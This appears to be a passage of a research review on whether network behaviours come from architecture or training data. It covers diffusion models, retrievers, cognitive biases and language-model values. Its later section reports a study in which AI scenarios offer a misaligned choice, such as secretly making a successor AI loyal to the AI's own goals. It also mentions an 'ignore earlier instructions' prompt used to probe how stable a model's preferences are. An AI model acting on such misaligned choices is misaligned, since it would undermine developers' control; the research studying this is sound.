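In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) kept the training set fixed at 1,000 CelebA faces and varied the U-Net's number of pooling layers, number of channels (the filters in each layer), and padding, which supplies values beyond the image border. Each version started from the same noise.

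| Version of the U-Net | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard, three pooling layers | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding, which joins opposite edges | Faces with features out of place |

The data were identical, so the differences must come from the networks. Locality doesn't explain all of them, because the standard version and the last two in the table have the same receptive field, the area of the input that can affect one output pixel. Kamb and Ganguli had also found that circular padding made generated digits look more like textures, as their theory predicted.

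A fully connected network has no built-in locality, because each unit receives every pixel. Such a network copied the training faces when its hidden layers had 1,000 units, but produced new, less detailed faces when they had 500 or 100. A network without locality can therefore avoid copying if a narrow layer limits what it can represent.

Levine and Weiss also proved that a linear denoiser generates pictures from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions) with the mean and covariance of the training data. Two datasets with the same mean and covariance therefore lead to the same output, even if one contains two clusters and the other three. If the denoiser is a polynomial of degree d, its output depends only on the first 2d moments of the data, which are averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. In these cases, the architecture determines which statistics of the data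 can affect the result.

They conclude that generating new and realistic pictures requires an architecture that matches the data. The theorems support this for simple denoisers, but the U-Net experiment used only one dataset. It shows that architecture matters for those faces, but testing whether the best architecture depends on the data would require a second dataset. An extra pooling stage normally adds weights as well as widening the receptive field, so the copying may partly reflect the network's size. The training set was also very small, which makes copying easier, and the four-pooling network might generate new faces if it were trained on many more.

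### Which claims conflict

Kamb and Ganguli disagree with Lukoianov and colleagues about why a U-Net is local, and the evidence here favours the data as the explanation. The U-Net's design allows it to use the whole image, but its sensitivity follows the correlations in the training set, and a transformer shows much the same pattern. The small ResNet's design does limit how much of the image it can use, although the data may favour an even smaller patch when the noise is weak.

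Most of Kamb and Ganguli's theory describes what a local denoiser will generate, whatever made it local. The same is true of *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which extends the theory to images made of discrete tokens. A 28 × 28 image of black and white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, but a 3 × 3 patch has only 512, so a local denoiser can find close matches for every patch of a new image. This explains how locality prevents copying, but the paper assumes that the denoiser is local.

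Levine and Weiss present their results as evidence against Lukoianov and colleagues, but they examined whether the finished pictures were new and realistic, while Lukoianov and colleagues examined which input pixels affect an estimate. Both findings can be true if correlations in the data shape the sensitivity maps while the architecture determines how closely a network fits its training images. In their revised abstract of October 2025, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture influences the quality of generated images, but say that its "primary role" is to capture the locality in the data. The change from new faces to copies seems too large to count as a difference in quality. Mapping the sensitivity of Levine and Weiss's five U-Nets would show whether their locality changed as well.

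The training procedure may matter too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion*, 2026) ignored the errors on a random share of each image's pixels during training. On 10,000 faces, where ordinary training became unstable, their method reduced the FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 13.7 to 5.1. They adopt the view that locality comes from the data and argue that their method weakens excessive correlations.

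Their calculation applies to images with pixels removed. Removing a share η of the pixels at random multiplies the correlation between any two pixels by 1 − η. But the method removes pixels only from the error, and the network still receives the whole noisy image. Averaged over the random choices, the new error is 1 − η times the old one, so the optimal denoiser stays the same. If the method changes a network's locality, it probably does so by changing the course of training rather than the optimal denoiser.

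### Local filters without convolution

A network can also learn the local filters that convolution builds in. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to distinguish artificial images with short-range correlations from those with longer-range correlations. The images were 28 × 28 pixels, and the network reached more than 98% accuracy.

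About half the hidden units developed local filters, with large weights in one small region and almost none elsewhere. The other units developed wave patterns across the whole image. To measure how local a filter is, Ingrosso and Goldt used

IPR = Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²

The measure of how concentrated a filter's weights are equals 1 if only one weight differs from zero, and 1/100 if 100 weights are equally large and the rest are zero. It rose during training for the local filters and stayed small for the wave-shaped ones. Different units covered different parts of the image with similar filters, much as a convolutional network applies one filter everywhere. On a version of the task with one-dimensional inputs, the learned filters strongly resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same data.

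As a control, they trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance. These images lacked sharp edges, and the network learned only wave patterns. The architecture was unchanged, so the local filters depended on higher-order structure, meaning relations among pixels that the covariance doesn't capture.

In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) investigated which kind of higher-order structure in the data matters for producing local filters. Their analysis of a single unit suggests that it is the distribution of values at each pixel. Local filters emerge most readily when every pixel takes one of two extreme values, as in an image with only black and white. Non-Gaussian data are not sufficient, because some non-Gaussian data with elliptical distributions did not produce local filters.

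This is compatible with the Wiener filter being local, even though the filter uses only the covariance, because the two results concern different kinds of locality. A denoiser has a separate output for each pixel, and the pixel's own noisy value is usually the most informative single input, so the weights centre on its position. A hidden unit in a classifier has no assigned position. When correlations are the same everywhere in an image, its principal components are waves that extend across the whole image, so learning from the covariance alone does not lead a unit to favour one place over another.

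Local filters can therefore come from the architecture in one network and from the data in another. A convolutional network with narrow filters has them whatever its training data, while the fully connected network developed them only when trained on suitable data. Both networks could end up with nearly the same filters, so inspecting a trained network's filters does not show which explanation applies, but retraining the network on the Gaussian control would.

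Learning this structure can take far more data than building it in. Ingrosso and Goldt cite earlier studies in which fully connected networks did not develop it without specially designed constraints and performed much worse than convolutional ones. In their own one-dimensional experiment, they used ten million training examples, though each input had only 100 values.

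## Crossing several architectures with several datasets

Most experiments described so far changed either the training data or the network and kept the other fixed. The effects they measured may differ for other networks or datasets. A crossed design trains every network on every dataset. It needs more training runs, but it can reveal an interaction, where the effect of the data depends on the network.

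### The arithmetic of an interaction

Suppose researchers train two networks on two datasets, X and Y, and measure how strongly each trained network shows some preference. These numbers are invented:

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Network 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Network 1 minus network 2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | |

The average data effect is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, and the average architecture effect is (0.1 − 0.3)/2 = −0.1. The interaction is the difference between the data effects in the two networks, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Subtracting the architecture effects on the two datasets gives the same number, 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4, so the interaction cannot be assigned to either factor alone.

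Suppose a researcher starts with network 1 on dataset X and changes one factor at a time. Switching the data lowers the score by 0.6 and switching the network lowers it by 0.1, so the data seem to matter six times as much. A colleague who starts with network 2 on dataset Y finds changes of 0.2 and 0.3, and concludes that the architecture matters more. Neither can predict the score of the untested combination by adding up the two changes. The first researcher would predict 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1 for network 2 on dataset Y, but the true score is 0.5, and this difference of 0.4 is the interaction.

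The averages can mislead too. An average architecture effect of −0.1 looks small, but only because effects of 0.1 and −0.3 partly cancel.

Researchers also report such results as shares of variance. The mean of the four scores is 0.55. Each score equals the mean plus or minus 0.2 for the data, 0.05 for the architecture and 0.1 for their interaction, with signs that depend on the combination. Dividing the square of each effect by the sum of the squares gives 76% for the data, 5% for the architecture and 19% for the interaction. The data's share would have been smaller if Y had been more like X, so any finding that data matter more than architecture depends on how different the chosen datasets and architectures were.

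An interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a change of data raises a preference from 50% to 80% in one network and from 80% to 94% in another. The effects differ in percentage points (30 and 14), but the odds roughly quadruple in both networks. The interaction in the table is more robust because network 1 has the higher score on X and the lower score on Y, and no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can remove that reversal.

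Chance can produce an apparent interaction as well, so the variation between seeds has to serve as a baseline. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and each combination has n runs, the standard errors are

average data effect: s/√n

interaction: 2s/√n

With s = 0.1 and three runs per combination, these are about 0.06 and 0.12. An interaction of 0.4 would be easy to detect, but one of 0.1 would not. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many runs. A single run per combination gives no direct estimate of the noise.

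### Eight document retrievers and four training sets

A dense retriever turns a search query and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings, and returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Dense retrievers often miss documents in which the relevant passage comes late. The cause could be the architecture, since causal attention favours early tokens, although retrievers without a causal mask have the same weakness. It could also be the training data, since news articles put the main points first, and the relevant text in MS MARCO, a popular training set of search queries, is mostly near the start.

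Yu, Han and Park (2026) crossed architecture with training data in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had a language model write queries that only one third could answer. Three other models then scored every query against every third, and Yu and colleagues kept a query only if all three gave the intended third the highest score by a clear margin. About 481,000 of 2.9 million queries passed.

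They built four training sets from these, with the answers all at the beginning, all in the middle, all at the end, or spread equally over the three. Each set had about 40,940 examples, with the same number from each of five ranges of document length, so neither size nor length could explain a difference between the sets.

They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set, for a total of 32 runs. Four were encoders, in which a token can draw on text before and after it, and four were decoders, which have a causal mask. The models had between 110 million and 1.1 billion weights. One decoder had no explicit position marking, and the other seven models used three different methods among them.

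All eight models retrieved documents best when the answer was near the position that their training set had emphasised. Retrieval was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right document was nearer the top of the first ten results. For questions answered in the first 100 characters of a document, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training that emphasised beginnings and 0.415 after training that emphasised ends. For answers after the first 500 characters, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends.

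To measure how much a retriever depends on position, Yu and colleagues used

sensitivity = 1 − (lowest score)/(highest score)

where the scores are those for different answer positions. GPT-2's sensitivity was 0.592 after training on beginnings, so its score in the worst position was only 41% of its score in the best. After balanced training it was 0.080. Across the models and benchmarks, balanced training reduced sensitivity by 56–87%, at little or no cost in average retrieval quality.

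Those percentages compare balanced training with the skewed set that made each model most sensitive. Compared with the skewed set that made each model least sensitive, balanced training reduced sensitivity by 39–76% on the one benchmark used for all eight models. The balanced version was the least sensitive in every case.

### The interaction in two of the retrievers

For two of the models, Yu and colleagues drew the training sets three times and reported average scores, which are enough to calculate a real interaction. The table shows the score for answers in the first 100 characters minus the score for answers after the first 500, so a positive number means a preference for early answers.

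| | Trained on beginnings | Trained on ends | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.237 | −0.189 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.289 | −0.302 | 0.591 |

The average data effect is 0.51. The average difference between the models is only 0.03 because differences of −0.05 and 0.11 partly cancel. The interaction is about 0.17, since the training data shifted Qwen3's preference further than ModernBERT's. The standard deviations of the underlying scores were at most 0.025, so this is probably not due to chance in which examples were drawn.

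Some of the interaction may come from subtracting the scores, because Qwen3 retrieves better overall and so has more room for large differences. If we divide the early score by the late score instead, training on beginnings rather than ends multiplies the ratio by 2.5 in ModernBERT and by 3.0 in Qwen3, so the interaction remains but is relatively smaller. The other six models had one run for each training set, so their differences are harder to interpret.

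A much larger interaction between data and architecture appeared when Yu and colleagues set BERT's position signals to zero before fine-tuning. With the signals in place, training on documents with answers at the beginning made the score fall by about 0.030 from each range of answer positions to the next, and training on documents with answers at the end made it rise by 0.048. Without the signals, both changes were practically zero, although the model could still retrieve documents. The decoder with no explicit position marking did learn the position preferences, presumably because a causal mask also gives a network information about order.

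### Position or content

Encyclopedia articles often begin by defining their subject, so a retriever trained on beginnings might have learned to favour definitions. Yu and colleagues tested this with another crossed design. They took passages from the beginning, middle and end of articles and placed each one in all three positions, changing only the order of the article's text.

The passage's current position accounted for 67–98% of the variance in average scores in the retrievers with skewed training, but 2% or less in those with balanced training. The passage's original role still mattered in some cases, accounting for 28% of the variance in Qwen3 after training on beginnings. The preferences also carried over from the English training queries to Korean questions written by people, so they can't depend only on quirks in how a language model writes English queries.

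Standard benchmarks can make a preference for the beginnings of documents look like better retrieval. In FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, most of the evidence is near the start of the documents. Retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 on it, while those with balanced training averaged 0.357. A developer who compared them only on FEVER would choose the more position-dependent retriever.

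### Earlier tendencies that may have persisted

The pretrained models already had position biases. Removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3's embedding about seven times as much as removing the first third (0.102 against 0.014), probably partly because Qwen3 takes the embedding from the document's last token. Training on beginnings reversed the pattern, so that removing the last third changed the embedding by 0.029 and removing the first third changed it by 0.257.

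Other models changed less completely. Yu and colleagues moved the relevant passage through ten positions in a document and measured how similar the document's embedding was to the query's. In five of the eight models, the position where similarity peaked followed the training set. GPT-2's similarity peaked at the last position after all three kinds of skewed training, even though its rankings did follow the data. BERT's peaked only just past the middle after training on ends, and the decoder without position marking still peaked at the beginning after training on middles.

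Yu and colleagues interpret GPT-2's late peak as a tendency that predates fine-tuning. Their earlier measurement gives this little support, because the pretrained GPT-2's document embeddings were almost equally similar to all ten parts of a document. But that measurement did not involve queries, so it could have missed a tendency that affects only the match between query and document. Alternatively, the late preference may have developed during fine-tuning because of something in GPT-2's design.

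### What fine-tuning can show about origin

The retriever study shows that fine-tuning data can create a position preference and determine its direction in models with quite different designs. By the definition used here, these preferences are data-inherited with respect to the fine-tuning data. So ordinary retrievers plausibly favour the beginnings of texts because of training sets like MS MARCO.

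Fine-tuning can override a pretrained model's preference whether it came from the architecture or from the pretraining data, so the ease of changing a preference is not evidence that data produced it. For instance, the U-shaped influence profile of untrained transformers comes from their design, but further training can change how a model uses different positions.

A preference that survives fine-tuning is just as ambiguous, because the fine-tuning may have been too short or contained too little evidence against it. Comparing the eight models with one another can't settle this, because they differ in pretraining as well as architecture. The rows of the retriever experiment are starting models, so the differences between them shouldn't be called architecture effects. Separating the effects of pretraining and architecture would require pretraining several architectures on several corpora and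 then fine-tuning all the resulting models.

### Two language models and two instruction datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a crossed design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test for it, they asked the model what share of a resource to allocate, once neutrally and once after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score compares the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1, and is positive if the model's answer shifts in the direction typical of people.

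The two starting models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers originally fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a dataset of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a large collection of single-turn tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset separately, a procedure they call cross-tuning. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models, and measured 32 biases in each.

Some scores varied widely between seeds. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, so a single run could have suggested a strong bias in either direction. Averaging over three seeds helped only partly. Across the biases, the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

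To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked which models lay close together. They used the silhouette score, among other measures. For one model it is

(b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b the average distance to models in the other group. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Grouping by starting model gave an average of 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The starting model therefore predicted the pattern of biases better than the instruction data did, but 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

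The individual biases show how varied the picture is. These four, averaged over three seeds, are chosen to illustrate different patterns:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

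Changing the starting model shifts the score for the framing effect (answering differently when the same facts are worded differently) by 0.38 on average, while changing the instruction data shifts it by less than 0.04. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, also depends more on the starting model. Negativity bias seems to depend more on the instruction data, although its scores varied widely between seeds.

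Three seeds are too few to tell whether dataset and architecture interact in the endowment effect, which is overvaluing something because one owns it. Training on Tulu-2 gives a lower score than training on Flan in OLMo and a higher one in T5, and the two differences are 0.52 apart. The standard error of this interaction is about 0.29, and the three T5 models trained on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51.

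### Training stages are not data and architecture

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases arise mainly during pretraining, which leaves open whether data or architecture causes them. OLMo and T5 learned from different corpora, but they also differ in size and architecture. T5 has an encoder and a decoder, while OLMo has only a decoder. Any of these differences could explain why the models group by the pretrained model they started from.

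Itzhak and colleagues also examined six models that other developers had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or the conversation dataset ShareGPT. Grouping by starting model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. Llama2 and Mistral are both decoders of about the same size, so the result doesn't require a large difference in architecture. That makes pretraining data a more likely explanation, but six models with different training procedures are weak evidence.

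The small effect of instruction data may also reflect the choice of datasets. Yu and colleagues built their training sets to contain opposite evidence about position, and fine-tuning determined the preference. Tulu-2 and Flan differ in format and subject matter, but nobody designed them to contain opposite evidence about framing or anchoring. If both contain similar evidence, or hardly any, swapping them will have little effect even on a bias that fine-tuning could easily change. The same problem can affect studies of how post-training changes a model's opinions. A fairer test would use two instruction datasets that differ only in how often their answers show a particular bias.

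The full experiment would pretrain two architectures on two corpora, then fine-tune each of the four pretrained models on two instruction datasets. With three fine-tuning seeds for each of the eight combinations, that makes 24 final models, and repeating the pretraining with different seeds would add more. Itzhak and colleagues considered varying the pretraining corpus too expensive, though it should be feasible with small models.

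### Starting weights as another factor

Bencomo and colleagues studied the effect of starting weights while controlling the architecture separately. They used meta-learning to prepare 430 networks of four types for three kinds of task. Meta-learning nearly removed the differences between architectures when the networks learned yes-or-no rules about 16 objects, but a large gap remained on handwritten characters.

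In the third kind of task, a network had to learn from a few noisy examples to compute the remainder after dividing a number by some divisor. In one version, the practice tasks used odd divisors and the test used even ones. In a harder version, the practice tasks used divisors up to 20 and the test used those from 21 to 40. The table gives the average squared error when the inputs were images of numbers and each task had 20 examples. Networks with random weights took ten training steps, and those with meta-learned weights took one.

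| | Even divisors, random start | Even divisors, meta-learned | Divisors 21–40, random start | Divisors 21–40, meta-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 35.1 | 1.0 | 60.1 | 62.3 |
| Convolutional | 35.4 | 1.2 | 55.9 | 65.6 |
| LSTM | 12.6 | 0.9 | 57.6 | 89.4 |
| Transformer | 8.8 | 2.5 | 49.5 | 79.6 |

On even divisors, meta-learning reduced the gap in error between the best and worst architectures from 26.6 to 1.6, but the ratio of worst to best error fell only from about 4 to about 3. The transformer had the lowest error when it started from random weights and the highest when it started from meta-learned ones, so the ranking of these architectures depended on the starting weights.

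On the larger divisors, every network did worse with meta-learned weights than with random ones. An LSTM, for example, kept producing curves like those from its practice tasks even though the new examples fitted a different function. The practice tasks had given it a strong prior that one update could not overcome.

In the handwriting task, the effect of the practice data clearly depended on the architecture. When Bencomo and colleagues restricted practice from all the training alphabets to only the ancient ones, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.8% in the convolutional network and from 89.6% to 55.4% in the transformer. The fully connected network fell from 75.3% to 60.1%, so it was less accurate than the transformer after practice on all the alphabets but more accurate after practice on the ancient ones. Having fewer alphabets doesn't explain the losses, because practice on only seven Middle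 Eastern alphabets caused almost none. Convolution seems to have compensated for something that the networks didn't learn from the ancient alphabets.

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that starting weights can matter more than architecture in some settings. Their method learned both the starting weights and how large each weight's update should be, while the networks that started from random weights used a standard optimiser. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better updates rather than better starting weights. Training from the meta-learned weights with the standard optimiser would separate the two effects.

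### When the architecture limits what data can teach

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) describes an artificial task in which architecture and dataset interact especially strongly. Each example is a point in a high-dimensional space. The two categories form two circles, one inside the other, on a plane, and every direction outside the plane contains only noise. Rotating the plane changes the dataset without making the circles any harder to separate in principle.

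A wide enough fully connected network with one hidden layer can learn the circles at any orientation. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network, rarely generalises when the orientation is random. Researchers who tested only one of these networks would have concluded either that orientation doesn't matter or that it matters a great deal, depending on which network they chose.

Movahedi and colleagues trace this to the input directions to which a network's output is sensitive. With random weights, ResNet18 is sensitive mainly to some directions, and they propose that training changes its behaviour only along those. If the plane extends in a direction outside this set, the network misses part of the signal and fits noise to reduce its training error. In this case, testing the network before training helps predict which datasets it can learn from.

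A network's size can similarly change what it learns from the same data. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained transformers of four sizes on the same video from cameras that people wore on their heads. Before training, all four grouped objects by colour. Afterwards, the three larger ones grouped them by shape, while the smallest had only partly learned to do so.

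There is some evidence of interactions in language models too. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) compared transformers with n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. They added biased text to the training data and found that the architectures responded differently and that some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately. The amount of biased text in a corpus is therefore not enough to predict how biased a model trained on it will be.

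### Comparing ready-made vision models

Training every combination is expensive, so researchers often compare models that already exist. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 vision models by how well their internal activity predicted people's brain responses to images. Its comparisons used models that differed in one respect and were otherwise similar. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses about equally well, as did models with different training objectives. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

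This supports the view that data matter more than architecture, at least on this measure. But the measure may not be sensitive enough to detect an effect of architecture. It fits a flexible statistical mapping from a model's activity to the brain's, and many models scored about equally high even though their internal representations clearly differed. The researchers suggest that such methods may be too flexible. Two networks could therefore have quite different priors and still get the same score.

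Ready-made models also cover the combinations of architecture, training method and dataset unevenly. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, transformers at first seemed to match human behaviour better than convolutional networks did, but the difference disappeared when the comparison included only recent designs. Training method and dataset size were also strongly correlated across the models, so their effects were hard to separate. If nearly all the models with one training method were trained on large datasets, some combinations of method and dataset size are missing, and statistical adjustment can estimate them only by assuming that the two factors don't interact.

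Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, avoided some of these problems by training their own versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, from scratch. The researchers varied the model's size, the amount of training and the type of image, and found that all three affected how well the models predicted brain activity. In the largest model, training raised the average correlation with brain scans from 0.03 to 0.09. Increasing the size from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the correlation at the end of training only from 0.096 to 0.107.

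Raugel and colleagues report that the factors also interact, but their design cannot test every pair. They compared photographs of everyday scenes, satellite images and microscope images of cells only in the version with 300 million weights, so their results don't show whether a larger model gains more from everyday photographs than from satellite images. Training a small and a very large version on each type of image would answer that question. Every model was a transformer, so the results also don't show whether a convolutional network would respond to the three types of image in the same way.

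## Where a language model's values come from

For testing purposes, a language model's values are patterns in what it endorses or chooses when a question has no single correct answer. The patterns must be stable enough to measure and compare between models, but the model need not have convictions in any deeper sense.

A model's values can be hard to identify. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that the values models express are inconsistent across use cases, so researchers average over many questions. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers took the average of these estimates over a topic as the model's value on it.

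Some of the earlier tests don't work for values. An untrained network produces no sentences about immigration, so it has no stance to measure. A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, can be nearly as hard to test. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice survey questions to three base models, which picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Most experiments have therefore changed the training text and measured the model's values once it could answer questions.

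### Text about AI in the pretraining corpus

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that stories and articles about dangerous AI teach models how an AI is supposed to behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI.

One of the four models was trained on the ordinary corpus. For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, about 9% of the pretraining data in total. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

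The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
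|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI produced a data-inherited preference, which carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover.

The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect hardly any preference. Adding misaligned documents also had no effect on the held-out scenarios. Filtering lowered both scores, but the filter removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI as well as negative discussion, so it is hard to say which kind mattered.

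Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them was 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training. It might have shrunk further if the post-training had covered deception and power-seeking, the risks in the test scenarios. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information.

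After post-training, contrary to expectation, the model pretrained on text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one pretrained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, we can't predict how pretraining text will affect a finished model's values from the base model alone.

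The timing of documents about aligned AI mattered less than one might expect. Adding them only in the last 1% of base training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout, although the late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

Each corpus had only one training run, because a run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The random seed is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. Like the earlier controlled-rearing studies, this one used only one type of architecture.

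### When stances change during post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation comes next and makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Bhatia and colleagues measured the stances of Llama and Qwen models at many points during both stages.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca is a set of synthetic tasks and answers. On immigration, training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca instead raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. This fits the examples in each dataset, since 72%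 of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then changed the models' values very little. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly expressed similar stances and differed in style, so they provided little signal for changing the values. The result therefore does not show that the values had become fixed.

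To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and marked one side as preferred. The result now depended on the algorithm. When supportive answers were preferred, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs, raised support for immigration by 0.53. When opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only partway toward opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises departures from the starting model, barely changed support in either case. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

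A value can therefore survive further training because the algorithm limits how much the model changes, even when the new data contain strong evidence against that value. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their finding that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values applies only to the stages they compared.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues varied the evidence in finer steps. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built eleven training sets in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point increments. They also compared groups by education and by religion.

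If a trained model matches the first group on n₁ questions and the second on n₂, its agreement score is

Agr = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

Suppose 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model matches Democrats on 90 questions and Republicans on 10. Its agreement score is 90%, so it has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

The models amplified the imbalance on questions that the training set covered in different words. The average amplification across mixtures and training methods ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. This average can't exceed 25 points, because each mixture limits how much amplification is possible. A model trained on a 70:30 mixture, for instance, can amplify the imbalance by at most 30 points. On questions that the training set did not cover, the preferences moved in the same direction but were usually weaker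 than the imbalance in the data.

Some amplification could come from how a model's answer is chosen. If a model assigns one answer a 70% probability and always outputs its most probable answer, it will give that answer every time. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the full probabilities, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The data determined which group a model favoured, but something else made the preference stronger than it was in the data. The training method is a likely cause. Liu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning alone with four longer sequences that added direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both. GRPO samples several answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The preference was amplified least when GRPO came last, and the training method made more difference than the base model.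 Having the models reason before answering removed most of the amplification.

On party questions, the three base models amplified the imbalance by almost the same amount, between 11.5 and 12.1 points. This is weak evidence about the effect of architecture, since all three are transformers of a similar design.

Liu and colleagues also trained eleven versions of a Llama model to have different party preferences, so they knew that these preferences came from data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set removed all of them. DPO on a balanced set left them almost unchanged, and removing strong preferences took a clear majority of opposing examples. A preference learned entirely from data can therefore remain after a reasonable attempt to remove it.

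Two models with similar agreement scores may differ in how stable their preferences are. Liu and colleagues instructed models that favoured Democratic answers to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican one. Among models trained in two stages, those that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched on 14% of the questions, while those that had started out neutral switched on 39%. A single agreement score doesn't measure this stability, which is part of what makes a pattern a value.

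### Preferences that come with the base model

Post-training can also leave differences between base models in place. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. Developers usually make them by fine-tuning a language model on human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

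Across ten reward models and 54 prompts, the models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The base models differed in the same way before any preference training.

To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues scored each possible next token by

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

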